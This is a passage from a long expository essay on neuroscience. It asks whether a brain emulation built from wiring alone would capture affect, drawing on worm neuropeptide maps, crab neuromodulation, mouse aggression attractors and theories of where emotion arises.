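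Neuropeptides were harder to map, because for many of them nobody knew the matching receptor. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, combined three kinds of data:

1. A laboratory screen had tested more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor. The team kept those that reacted at low concentrations, which left 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene.
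2. Measurements of gene expression in single neurons showed which cells use each gene. The team chose a strict threshold, so the map probably misses some cells.
3. Anatomy limited how far a peptide could travel. In the "short-range" version, two neurons count as connected only if their fibres run in the same bundle. In the "mid-range" version, it is enough that they share a region of the body, such as the head.

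Both versions are far denser than the wiring. The table's figure for monoamine overlap comes from Bentley and colleagues, and the other figures come from Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues.

| Network | Share of all possible connections that exist | Share of those that coincide with synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% | – |
| Monoamines | 2.4% | 4% |
| Neuropeptides, short-range | 34% | 5% |
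| Neuropeptides, mid-range | 44% | 4% |

The small overlap is a little misleading, because the peptide network is so large that synapses could cover only a small part of it in any case. About two thirds of the worm's synaptic connections (1,522 of roughly 2,300) are between neurons that also have a possible peptide link. Peptides could also link tens of thousands of pairs that have no synapse between them.

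The map also changes which neurons look important. Six neurons have more peptide connections than any of the main hubs of the wiring diagram, although their own wiring is unremarkable. Earlier work had linked three of the six, the AVK pair and PVT, to sleep and arousal. Two other neurons, called CAN, have no chemical synapses and would look almost irrelevant on a wiring diagram, but a worm dies without them. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues found that the CAN neurons exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system.

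These maps show where signaling could happen. A neuron that makes a peptide may rarely release it, and a receptor that responds in a dish may do little in the animal. Bentley and colleagues point out that we don't know how strong most of these links are or whether they excite or inhibit. Many receptors also have no known partner yet, so the true peptide network could be denser than the maps show.

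### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues tested which signals travel between a worm's neurons by activating one neuron at a time and recording the others. The worms were genetically modified to make two proteins, one that activates a neuron when light hits it and another that glows when a neuron is active. Each worm was awake but held still, and every 30 seconds the team aimed a pulse of light, lasting less than a second, at a single neuron. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

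They then simulated the same experiment from the anatomy. Their model took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign from gene expression, and let signals spread along every possible route. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair, the model scored below 0. When the team adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the data as well as possible, without adding new connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

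The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that dense-core vesicles need to release their contents. The mutation disrupts signalling by neuropeptides and monoamines but leaves ordinary synapses working. The anatomical model fit the mutants better than it fit normal worms, as expected if unwired signals were part of the problem. The fit was still poor, which suggests the wiring diagram also lacks other things, such as correct connection strengths and timing.

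In 53 pairs, a signal passed reliably in normal worms and reliably failed to pass in the mutants. These pairs are the best candidates for purely unwired communication. The neuron RID, which makes only a few weak synapses, illustrates such communication. Stimulating it caused strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond, and those responses shrank or vanished in the mutants. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID produces. Earlier studies had also linked RID to sleep and arousal.

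Many of these neuropeptide signals took effect about as fast as ordinary transmitters, which was unexpected because neuropeptides are usually thought to act slowly. The Transmitter reports that they acted within a second of the stimulation, whereas earlier studies had found delays ranging from tens of milliseconds to minutes.

These results call for caution because the added genes made the worms crawl at less than a fifth of their normal speed, and their neurons may not have signalled normally either. The model also relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. But some of the mismatch is visible without the model, because many pairs of neurons joined by a synapse reliably showed no response. Randi and colleagues add that a worm is so small that peptides can quickly diffuse across its head. In a mammal, peptide signalling might be slower, weaker or more local.

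The evidence from the worm's feeding organ, the pharynx, is mixed. The Simons Foundation (2022) reported that structure and function agreed better in the pharynx, which has less unwired signalling. We would expect this if unwired signals cause the mismatch elsewhere. Yet in the peptide map, every type of pharyngeal neuron has many possible connections, and at least 90 per cent of the incoming ones start outside the pharynx. Most of these connections may usually be inactive, or may act too slowly to show up in a 30-second recording.

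The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes two 2025 preprints that found the worm's synaptic map can predict neuronal activity, even though it looks little like the functional map. A better method may therefore get more information from a connectome than Randi and colleagues' model did.

Fast peptides make it more likely that a wiring-only emulation has faulty affective circuits. But AVD, one of the cell types that appeared often among the 53 pairs, helps the worm crawl backwards. If peptides matter that much for movement, an emulation without them should fail at movement too, and its builders would notice. The worrying omissions are those that don't change behaviour in the test. Randi and colleagues raise the possibility that some connections work only in certain internal states. An emulation could lack such a connection and still pass every test it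 takes while calm and well fed.

### Mammalian maps are mostly maps of cortex

No mammal has anything like the worm's set of maps. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. The human equivalent is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* puts the current limit for synapse-level imaging at about a cubic millimetre.

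Zanichelli and colleagues' table of electron microscopy reconstructions lists only cortex for mice and humans. The only brainstem in the table is from the larval zebrafish. Cortex is a sensible place to start for studying vision or memory, but it is less helpful for studying the brainstem or the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormone release.

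Researchers have made good progress with the larval zebrafish, though mostly on sight and eye movement. *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* describes imaging a whole brain and tracing a network of 208 neurons in it that process visual motion. Models based on the fish's wiring have predicted how its brainstem turns brief commands into a steady eye position. A brainstem map therefore doesn't automatically lead to a model of affect, because somebody also has to trace and test the cells involved in it.

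A block of cortex contains fibres from the brainstem that carry serotonin or noradrenaline, but the edge of the block cuts them off, so the map cannot show the cells they came from or what makes those cells fire. Bentley and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 100,000 neurons make all the serotonin in a human brain, about one in a million, so a project could map most of the brain's neurons and still miss all of these.

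### Signals from the body

Even a perfect map of the whole brain would not include the organs that make hormones. The adrenal glands sit on top of the kidneys, the thyroid is in the neck, and insulin comes from the pancreas. Researchers also often wash out the blood that carries these hormones when they pump preservative through a brain's vessels.

Blood-borne signals reach the brain by several routes. The cells lining most of its blood vessels are tightly packed and form the blood–brain barrier, which keeps out many substances. Cortisol and the sex hormones dissolve in fat, so they can pass through the cell membranes. Insulin is too large to do this and needs proteins to carry it across. In a few small areas, including one in the brainstem that can trigger vomiting, the barrier is leaky and substances in the blood can reach neurons more directly. Some gut hormones don't need to enter the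 brain, because they act on the endings of the vagus nerve, which carries the signal to the brainstem.

Many of these signals run in loops. Under stress, the hypothalamus signals the pituitary gland, the pituitary signals the adrenal glands through the blood, and the adrenals release cortisol. When the cortisol reaches the brain, it dampens the original signal. In an emulation of the brain alone, the hypothalamus could still send its signal, but there would be no adrenal glands to release the cortisol that dampens it. Even perfectly copied neurons might therefore behave like neurons in a body without adrenal glands.

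Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated this. They proposed simulating a body along with the brain, and thought it "somewhat likely" that the simulation would have to include the body's chemistry. They estimated that this would involve 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over about a second or longer. That is slow for a computer, so simulating them would take little computation compared with simulating the neurons.

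Knowing which body to simulate is harder. An average set of glands would give the emulation average hormone levels. If the original person had an underactive thyroid, which can cause low mood and fatigue, the emulation might feel better than they did. That may benefit the emulation, but it is a failure of affective fidelity. A few blood tests before the scan would help by measuring the person's own hormone levels.

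Connectomes are beginning to include more of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, published in Nature in June 2026, that identifies the muscles and organs its neurons connect to. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, compares earlier maps to "a brain in a vat". One cluster of neurons links vision and touch to cells that release hormones, and the team thinks it handles threats, perhaps by freeing stored energy so that the fly can flee. The map shows where such hormone-releasing cells get their input, but researchers would still have to measure how much hormone is in a frightened fly.

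### Adding the chemistry later

The optimistic view is that there are only a few kinds of neuromodulator and they spread widely, so builders could get the wiring right first and then add a modest number of chemical levels.

The 2008 roadmap supports only part of this. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would "very likely" need to include neuromodulators that nobody had yet discovered, but they rated the difficulty of including them as "minor" because they would resemble the known ones. They counted about 10 major transmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, expected perhaps 50 more, and called it a "sizeable challenge" to model all of these interactions quantitatively. These judgments are compatible because adding one more chemical to a program is easy, but finding out how much of it each cell releases, and how it affects every kind of cell that detects it, could take years of experiments.

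Signals also vary in how far they spread. If a substance quickly fills a large volume, the simulation needs only a coarse grid, with one concentration for each large block of tissue. Nitric oxide, a gas that can travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres, is a fairly good example. Dopamine from a single release can be detected only up to about 0.02 millimetres away, roughly the width of a cell body or two, and half of it is gone in a tenth of a second. For signals like that, builders may need to track concentrations at nearly the scale of single neurons.

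The worm's two networks divide along similar lines. Its monoamines fit the optimists' picture quite well, with 18 neurons broadcasting to most of the others. A builder could make a reasonable first draft of this network by adding four chemicals and a list of receptors. The peptides don't fit the picture, because more than half of the worm's neurons belong to the densely interconnected core of the peptide network, and each neuron makes its own combination of peptides. Mammals seem to pose a similar difficulty, since Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that most, if not all, neurons in the mouse cortex make several neuropeptides and have receptors for several.

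Researchers can already recover some of the missing chemistry. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained software to identify a fly neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* calls the method's accuracy impressive but adds that there is still no robust way to detect modulation by peptides. A transmitter's effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors, which the software doesn't detect. Another difficulty is that some neurons release more than one transmitter. Randi and colleagues' mammalian examples include the brainstem's serotonin cells, some of which also release glutamate, and a group of dopamine cells.

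Expansion microscopy may help more. Researchers soak preserved tissue in a gel that swells, which spreads the tissue out until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish its parts. A light microscope can also show specific molecules that researchers have tagged with coloured labels. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, used a method of this kind to trace neurons and their synapses in mammalian tissue, which had previously required an electron microscope. In principle, one scan could then show both the wiring and the location of chosen receptors. The tissue would still be dead, so the scan could show how much of a peptide a neuron had stored but not how often the neuron released it.

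Gene-expression atlases, which list the genes that each type of cell uses, made the worm's chemical maps possible. The worm is an easy case because each of its neurons has a name and appears in almost the same place in every animal. In most other species, according to Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, researchers can't yet match the cell types in an atlas to individual neurons on a connectome. An atlas also describes typical animals, while the genes a cell uses can change with age and experience. An atlas might be enough to give an emulated mouse the normal chemistry of a mouse, but it would not capture how months of stress had changed one particular mouse.

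The most ambitious proposal is to collect all the data from the same animals. Existing data on the worm's genes, wiring and activity came from different worms, which makes them hard to combine. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) proposes stimulating and recording every neuron in a living worm, then expanding the same worm's tissue to map its wiring and molecules. With data from enough worms, researchers could learn to infer what a neuron does from its molecules. They could test the resulting model by removing an ion channel from it and comparing it with a worm that lacks the same channel. Boyden and Körding hope such a model would also let people study internal states with no obvious link to behaviour.

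This plan depends on being able to stimulate and record nearly every neuron, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to remain extremely difficult in whole mammalian brains. Anyone emulating a mouse or a person would have to apply rules learned in smaller animals to a scan of dead tissue. For mouse cortex, they could at least check the results against recordings from up to about a million neurons at once. Checking the chemistry would be harder, because existing sensors that work in living brains detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals.

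## How do chemical signals change what a fixed circuit does?

A neuromodulator can change what a circuit does without changing any of its connections, and the effect often lasts far longer than any single signal between neurons. An emulation with perfect wiring could therefore be stuck in the wrong mode. Whether a test would reveal the fault depends on what the mode changes and how long the test lasts.

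### From release to response

At an ordinary synapse, a pulse releases a transmitter, which crosses a gap only about 20 nanometres wide. Many of the receptors on the other side are themselves ion channels, which open as soon as the transmitter binds. According to *Communication Networks in the Brain*, current starts to flow in the receiving cell 1 to 2 milliseconds after the pulse.

Monoamines and neuropeptides mainly use volume transmission, which means that they spread through the fluid between cells, as Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024) explain in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*. If nothing removed them, their concentration at a distance r from the release site would peak after a time

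t = r² / 6D

where D measures how fast the substance spreads. For dopamine in brain tissue, D is roughly 300 square micrometres per second. Dopamine would then take about 0.2 seconds to travel 0.02 millimetres and nearly 6 seconds to travel 0.1 millimetres. At the rate at which dopamine disappears, three quarters of it is gone after 0.2 seconds and practically all of it after 6. Some of the worm peptides that Randi and colleagues studied took effect within a second, so by the same formula they had probably crossed only a few hundredths of a millimetre.

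Most receptors for neuromodulators are G-protein-coupled receptors, which work through a chain of reactions inside the cell and are not channels themselves. When a modulator binds, the receptor activates a G protein on the inner side of the membrane, and the G protein splits in two. One part can attach to a potassium channel and open it. Potassium then flows out, carrying positive charge, so the cell's voltage falls and it needs more input to fire. Dopamine and opioid receptors can both act this way, according to *Structural mechanism underlying G protein family-specific regulation*. The channels typically begin to open within about a tenth of a second.

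The other part of the G protein can act on enzymes that make a second messenger, a small molecule such as cyclic AMP that spreads through the cell and alters many of its channels. This usually takes seconds. These reactions can also change which proteins the cell makes, so the effects may last for minutes or longer, as *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* describes.

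| | Fast synapse | Typical neuromodulator |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to the receptor | Under a microsecond | About 0.2 seconds for 0.02 mm |
| Binding to first electrical effect | A millisecond or less | A tenth of a second to several seconds |
| Duration of the effect | Milliseconds | Seconds, minutes or longer |

A simple formula shows two ways in which the neuron's behaviour can change. Suppose it fires at a rate

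f = g × (u − θ)

whenever its input u is above a threshold θ, and otherwise stays silent. A modulator that opens potassium channels mostly raises θ, which makes the neuron less excitable. A modulator can also change the gain g, which is how much the firing rate rises for each extra bit of input. Acetylcholine, for example, can suppress some of the potassium currents that normally slow a neuron down as it fires, so the same input produces more pulses.

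### A choice test that misses the gain

In a simple example, a fast unit with no threshold has activity x = g·u. The input u changes from moment to moment, while a slow modulator sets g and holds it for minutes. An animal compares two options, with inputs of 1.0 and 0.6, and picks the one that gives the higher x. Downstream, an alarm unit fires if x exceeds 1.5.

| | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
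| Activity for option A (u = 1.0) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Activity for option B (u = 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Choice | A | A |
| Alarm unit | Silent | Fires for A |

The animal picks A either way, and the same holds for any pair of options, because multiplying both activities by the same positive number never changes which is larger. Suppose the original's gain varies between 1 and 2, and a team builds an emulation with g fixed at 1. The emulation will make every choice correctly, but its alarm unit won't fire when the original's would. Since a faulty emulation passes a test of choices as often as a sound one, no number of correct choices is evidence about the gain.

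The opposite fault is also possible. The alarm fires whenever u is above 1.5/g, so the threshold is 1.5 at a gain of 1 and 0.75 at a gain of 2. If g were frozen at 2, the emulation would still make all the right choices, but its alarm would fire at inputs that the original would ignore in its calmer state.

The example assumes that the modulator affects both options equally. If it doubled the gain for B alone, B's activity would rise to 1.2 and the animal would switch to B. Hunger plausibly acts in a similar way, making food more attractive relative to everything else, so a choice between food and company could reveal a faulty hunger signal.

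It also assumes that the animal always picks the option with the higher activity. Real choices are noisy, and a common way to model this is

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x_A − x_B)/s))

where s is the amount of noise. With s = 0.4, the animal chooses A 73 per cent of the time at a gain of 1 and 88 per cent at a gain of 2. A few hundred trials would probably be enough to tell these apart, provided that the testers compare how often the emulation picks A with how often the original does, and know which state the original was in.

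Neurons also have a maximum firing rate. If x could not rise above 1.0, both options would reach that limit at a gain of 2 and the animal would have to guess. The alarm might also interrupt the choice, for instance by making the animal run away. And if higher activity leads to faster decisions, measuring decision times would reveal the frozen gain even if every choice were correct. The example therefore supports no transfer only for tests that record just the final choice.

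### One crab circuit, several rhythms

The best-known evidence that chemical signals can reconfigure a circuit comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that moves a crab's or lobster's stomach. It has only 26 to 30 neurons, according to *Dopamine*, a review of how that chemical affects movement circuits. These neurons produce a fast "pyloric" rhythm for filtering food and a slower "gastric mill" rhythm that drives teeth inside the stomach to chew it.

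The neuroscientist Eve Marder and her colleagues showed that the same circuit in this ganglion changes its activity in response to different neuromodulators, as *Women in Neuroscience* recounts. When she began working on the ganglion, the common view was that a circuit's connections fixed its output. Researchers have now found more than 30 substances that modulate the circuit, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022). Some arrive in the crab's blood as hormones, and others come from neurons in nearby ganglia whose fibres run down a single nerve.

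That anatomy is convenient for experiments. Researchers remove the ganglion with its nerves, keep it alive in a dish and record the pulses that would normally go to the muscles. Then they block or cut the incoming nerve, which removes most of the natural supply of modulators but leaves the circuit intact. They also add chosen substances to the dish.

In each cycle of the pyloric rhythm, one interneuron and two motor neurons fire together as a pacemaker, then a single LP neuron fires, and then a group of three to five PY neurons fires. *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* (2015) found that removing the incoming modulators slowed the cycle and changed when the neurons fired within it.

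Adding a modulator can change which rhythms a neuron takes part in. The LPG neuron is electrically coupled to the pacemaker and usually fires only in the fast rhythm. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024), researchers added the neuropeptide Gly¹-SIFamide and silenced the LP neuron, to imitate what happens when a particular neuron releases the peptide naturally. LPG then alternated between short bursts in time with the fast rhythm and longer bursts in time with the slow one. A wiring diagram of LPG's connections would not show this change.

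Dopamine alone affects every part of the pyloric circuit, including several kinds of ion channel, the strength of synapses and the place on the fibre where pulses begin. These changes are much more complicated than a single increase in gain across the whole circuit, but that also makes them easier to detect when testing an emulation. A model of the ganglion without modulators would run its fast rhythm at the wrong speed, so a good enough test of movement would reveal the error.

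*Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) found that medium concentrations of modulators acting together made the rhythms of different crabs more alike. Circuits with underlying differences can thus behave similarly under one mixture of chemicals and less similarly under another. An emulation that matches its original in one chemical state may therefore differ from it in others.

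### Roaming and dwelling in worms

*C. elegans* switches between two ways of feeding, roaming and dwelling. A roaming worm crosses a lawn of bacteria quickly and rarely turns, while a dwelling worm moves slowly, turns often and stays in a small area. *Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States* (Flavell, Pokala and colleagues, 2013) shows how two neuromodulators control the switch.

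Researchers began with 57 mutant strains of worm, each lacking a particular receptor or part of an electrical synapse. They left each worm alone on a bacterial lawn for 16 hours and counted how many of 86 grid squares its tracks entered. Normal worms explored about 70 per cent of the lawn. Worms without the serotonin receptor MOD-1 explored more, and worms without the receptor for the neuropeptide PDF explored much less.

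The team then filmed worms for 90 minutes at a time and used a statistical model to divide the films into periods of roaming and dwelling. In normal worms, dwelling periods lasted about eight minutes on average. About 85 per cent of roaming periods were of a short type averaging 75 seconds, and the rest averaged nearly nine minutes. Dwelling became shorter and roaming longer in worms without MOD-1, while the reverse happened in worms without PDF signalling.

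To test whether these signals could trigger the switch, Flavell and colleagues added light-sensitive proteins to chosen cells:

| One minute of light used to | Worms that switched | Controls that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Activate serotonin neurons in roaming worms | 70% began dwelling | 19% |
| Imitate PDF's effect inside its target cells in dwelling worms | 77% began roaming | 11% |

The new states continued after the light went off and lasted about as long as natural ones, or longer. In another experiment, using light to silence the cells with MOD-1 receptors for two minutes prolonged dwelling by eight minutes. A brief chemical signal can therefore change behaviour for much longer than the signal lasts.

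Serotonin does this through MOD-1, which is an ion channel and not one of the slow receptors described above. Part of the persistence seems to come from the neurons that release the serotonin. One pair, NSM, had bursts of activity that lasted about a minute, and worms slowed down as these bursts began. *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states* (2021) found that NSM activity was less persistent in worms that could not make serotonin. In worms without PDF signalling, NSM was sometimes active at the same time as neurons that are normally active during roaming. An emulation that modelled every modulator as acting only through slow receptors would miss these interactions.

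As in the chemical maps of the whole worm, these routes do not follow the wiring. None of the chemical connections that Flavell and colleagues identified coincided with a synapse.

Worms without PDF signalling still crawled with a nearly normal wave-like motion and still responded to touch, which may be the most useful detail for testing an emulation. They moved more slowly while roaming, but a tester who only touched them and watched them crawl would find little wrong. The fault was obvious after 16 hours on a lawn. Worms lacking both MOD-1 and the PDF receptor still switched between roaming and dwelling, but both states were short. An emulation with the same fault would show both behaviours in a brief demonstration, so it would take a longer one to reveal that neither lasts.

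A single serotonin level for the whole worm may not be enough either. According to *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions* (2026), serotonin from NSM promotes dwelling, while serotonin from another pair of neurons, ADF, promotes roaming through a different receptor. Flavell and colleagues had found no effect on exploration when they removed serotonin from ADF or tested mutants lacking that receptor, so ADF's role may depend on the test conditions.

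Flavell and colleagues suggest that emotional states might share mechanisms with these feeding states, but they did not measure anything like emotion. The next experiments come closer to measuring emotion.

### Anger that outlasts the fight

If a strange male enters a male mouse's cage, the resident often sniffs him, then mounts him as a show of dominance, then attacks. Researchers can trigger an attack by stimulating neurons in one part of the hypothalamus. But recordings had shown that few of these neurons fire specifically during attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) looked for a pattern in the activity of the whole group.

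The recordings came from tiny microscopes mounted on the heads of freely moving mice. Nair and colleagues fitted a mathematical model that reduced the activity of many neurons to seven or eight underlying quantities, without telling the model what the mouse was doing. Each quantity rises with input and then decays. If the input stops, the fraction left after a time t is

e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the time constant. In each of six mice, one quantity decayed far more slowly than the others. With a time constant of 100 seconds, which is typical of what the team found, 82 per cent of the activity remains after a pause of 20 seconds. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only 2 per cent would remain.

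The slow quantity was low while the mouse sniffed, higher while it mounted and highest while it attacked, and it stayed high between attacks. An attack lasted 4.9 seconds on average, but the corresponding state of the model lasted 79.5 seconds, so the neurons were not simply tracking the mouse's movements. After the intruder had gone, the activity took tens of seconds to fade.

Neuroscientists call such a pattern a line attractor. The activity behaves like a ball in a long, nearly level gully. A ball pushed up the side soon rolls back down, but one pushed along the gully stays in its new place. The ball's position along the gully represents how aggressive the mouse is. Across 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more time attacking (r² = 0.77). The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show whether slow neurons make a mouse aggressive or fighting keeps the neurons active.

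In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested whether the neurons themselves hold the state. The mice's heads were held still, so they couldn't fight, but these neurons also respond when a mouse watches others fight. The team identified the cells that contributed most to the slow quantity, removed the other mice and used a laser to activate just five of those cells for two seconds, every 20 seconds. Activity rose with each pulse and did not fall back to its starting level before the next one. When the team activated five cells from a faster-changing group instead, the activity faded between pulses.

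The mice showed no obvious change in behaviour while this was happening. This is only weak evidence that the state has no outward effect, because the mice couldn't have attacked anything. But it shows that a neural state linked to aggression can build up in an animal that looks much the same.

Vinograd and colleagues then simulated the network to find out what could keep it active for so long. At the connection density they had measured, the simulated networks lost activity too quickly when signals lasted a tenth of a second, as they do at fast synapses, but reproduced the build-up when signals lasted about 20 seconds. This suggested that neuromodulators were involved, and neuropeptides were obvious candidates.

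In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues edited the genes of these neurons in adult mice to disrupt their receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin, two neuropeptides involved in social behaviour, and then recorded the neurons' activity. The line attractor disappeared, but the neurons' overall activity and their selectivity for males or females and for particular behaviours fell only slightly.

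In an emulated mouse with the same fault, neurons would respond almost normally to an intruder and would still distinguish a male from a female, but their response would not persist as it should. A team that checked average firing rates, or tested whether the mouse recognised other mice by sex, would probably rate the emulation highly.

The fault did make the edited mice attack less, though. In Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain*, Mountoufaris says that they fought with less vigour but did not stop fighting altogether. A test might well detect the missing signals if it put an emulated mouse with an intruder for several minutes and checked whether the mouse fought as long and as hard as the original had. This supports partial transfer, on the fairly demanding condition that the test provokes the state in question and lasts long enough to show whether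 it persists.

Hormones and hunger can change the attractor too. In female mice, nearby neurons have a similar slow pattern that tracks sexual receptivity. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024) found that this pattern appears and disappears over days with the oestrus cycle. The neurons' average activity stays much the same throughout the cycle, so measuring only the average would miss the change. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* describes a preprint in which hungry male mice entered the aggressive state faster and left it more slowly, while starving mice lost the attractor. An emulation without hunger might therefore get aggression wrong as well as appetite.

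The researchers call these states affective because they vary in intensity and outlast their causes, as emotions do. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, say only that such states may contribute to emotional feelings in humans. The experiments measured neural activity and fighting, so they don't show whether a mouse feels angry.

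### Models that include acetylcholine

Some brain models now include neuromodulators. Two published in 2026 add acetylcholine, which helps switch the cortex between sleep and waking.

In *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) studied the patch of cortex that receives touch signals from a rat's hind leg. They stained tissue from two-week-old rats to measure the fibres that carry acetylcholine, serotonin and the chemical family that includes dopamine and noradrenaline. They then added simplified versions of these fibres to an existing detailed model of the patch.

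The fibres are sparse, but activating them changed the whole network. Acetylcholine suppressed slow waves and made the neurons fire less in step, much as happens when an animal wakes. Dopamine and serotonin also suppressed slow waves, and serotonin produced a faster rhythm. The team tried releasing acetylcholine at synapses and diffusely into the surrounding tissue. The timing matched experiments better when the release was at synapses or spread only weakly, so acetylcholine in this patch may spread less widely than the usual picture of volume transmission suggests.

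The model leaves out most of the chain of reactions inside the cell. Instead, a modulator adds an electrical current to the receiving neuron, with a size and timing chosen to match recordings. Colangelo and colleagues say that too little is known about the internal signalling in each type of cell to model it explicitly. This simplification may be good enough for rhythms lasting a fraction of a second, but it would be a poor way to model a month of low mood, which could involve changes in the proteins a cell makes.

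The other model covers the whole human cortex, but much more coarsely. EBRAINS's *New brain model suggests how regional chemistry shapes large-scale neural activity* describes how Dalla Porta and colleagues divided the cortex into 68 regions and gave each its own density of a type of acetylcholine receptor. With realistic differences between regions, the regions coordinated their activity better and information flowed more effectively between them than in a version where all the regions were the same. Slow waves like those of sleep also appeared in some regions while the rest of the cortex stayed in a waking state, as happens in real brains during lapses of attention and after too little sleep.

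An emulation therefore needs its acetylcholine receptors in the right places as well as the right amount of acetylcholine. But both results concern rhythms and coordination in the cortex, and neither model was tested for pain, fear or mood. Colangelo and colleagues also had to switch on the modulatory fibres directly, because the cells that send them lie outside the patch, whereas in a living rat a sudden noise can switch them on.

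## Which parts of the brain produce affect?

Detailed maps of mouse and human brains so far cover pieces of cortex, and most of the tests proposed for an emulated person measure abilities that rely heavily on cortex. Passing those tests is decent evidence that the emulation also feels correctly if cortex produces affect, but it may be very weak evidence if affect comes from the brainstem or from a few small clusters of cells elsewhere. Neuroscientists defend all three views of where affect comes from.

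### The brainstem view

Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, held that fear and other basic emotions are feelings that arise in circuits below the cortex, and that humans share these circuits with other mammals. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) offers a reason why feeling might start so deep in the brain. An animal constantly has to decide what to do, where to direct its actions and which need is most urgent, and each decision depends on the others. Merker thinks the upper brainstem and the region around the hypothalamus settle all three together, using a simulation of the animal's body in its surroundings. He considers this simulation, biased by the animal's needs, the most basic form of experience, and thinks the cortex makes its contents richer.

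His example is breathing, which normally needs no attention. When air runs out, the animal may have to act, perhaps by clearing its airway or climbing out of a pit, and the need for air becomes a powerful feeling of suffocation. An animal doesn't need sophisticated cognition to feel this.

Merker builds on the work of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper. Penfield removed large pieces of cortex from patients with epilepsy under local anaesthetic. The patients all stayed conscious and kept talking throughout, but each still had plenty of cortex left.

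In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) attribute affect to two brain systems. The first keeps the brain awake. It is a network of more than two dozen clusters of cells, including those that supply noradrenaline and serotonin. They think the second, the periaqueductal gray, makes being awake feel good or bad. This column of tissue surrounds a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain and combines signals about pain, the state of the body and external threats. Stimulating one part of it makes an animal flee or cry out, and stimulating another makes the animal freeze. Like the neurologist Antonio Damasio, they think consciousness begins with feelings about the state of the body, such as hunger and pain.

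The best evidence that the upper brainstem produces feelings comes from damage to one part of it, the periaqueductal gray. Destroying most of this region on both sides abolishes nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness in several mammals, while smaller injuries can leave an animal awake with a blank stare. But the same tissue helps produce cries and defensive movements, so an animal that has lost it might still have feelings that it can't express. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls the brainstem view a distinctly minority one. Most researchers think the upper brainstem makes experience possible without producing it, much as a power supply lets a computer run without doing any of the computing.

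If Sal-Sarria and colleagues are right, whether a memory test would reveal a fault in affect depends on which system is faulty. An emulation with a faulty waking system would probably be too drowsy to take the test. A fault in the periaqueductal gray would be easier to miss, because a memory test involves no pain or threat.

Merker's version seems to allow more transfer, because the system that produces feeling also helps to choose every action. However, he suggests that the final choice happens in the zona incerta, a strip of cells beneath the thalamus, and he reports that rats with damage there show no conspicuous deficits. He would expect them only to divide their effort slightly less well between competing needs, and a maze with one reward at the end would not reveal that.

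### The cortical view

LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, define fear as the conscious feeling of being in danger. They argue that this feeling does not arise in the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe that many researchers have treated as the brain's fear centre. In their account, the amygdala is part of a "defensive survival circuit" that unconsciously detects threats and makes the body respond. Fear arises later, when cortical networks that also serve attention and working memory represent the person as being in danger. These networks also produce conscious sight, so the experiences of seeing a snake and fearing it arise in the same networks from different inputs.

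They offer several kinds of evidence:

- People's reports of fear correlate poorly with their bodily responses to threats.
- Threatening pictures shown too briefly for people to notice activate the amygdala and cause bodily responses, but people don't report fear.
- The same happens in blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see.
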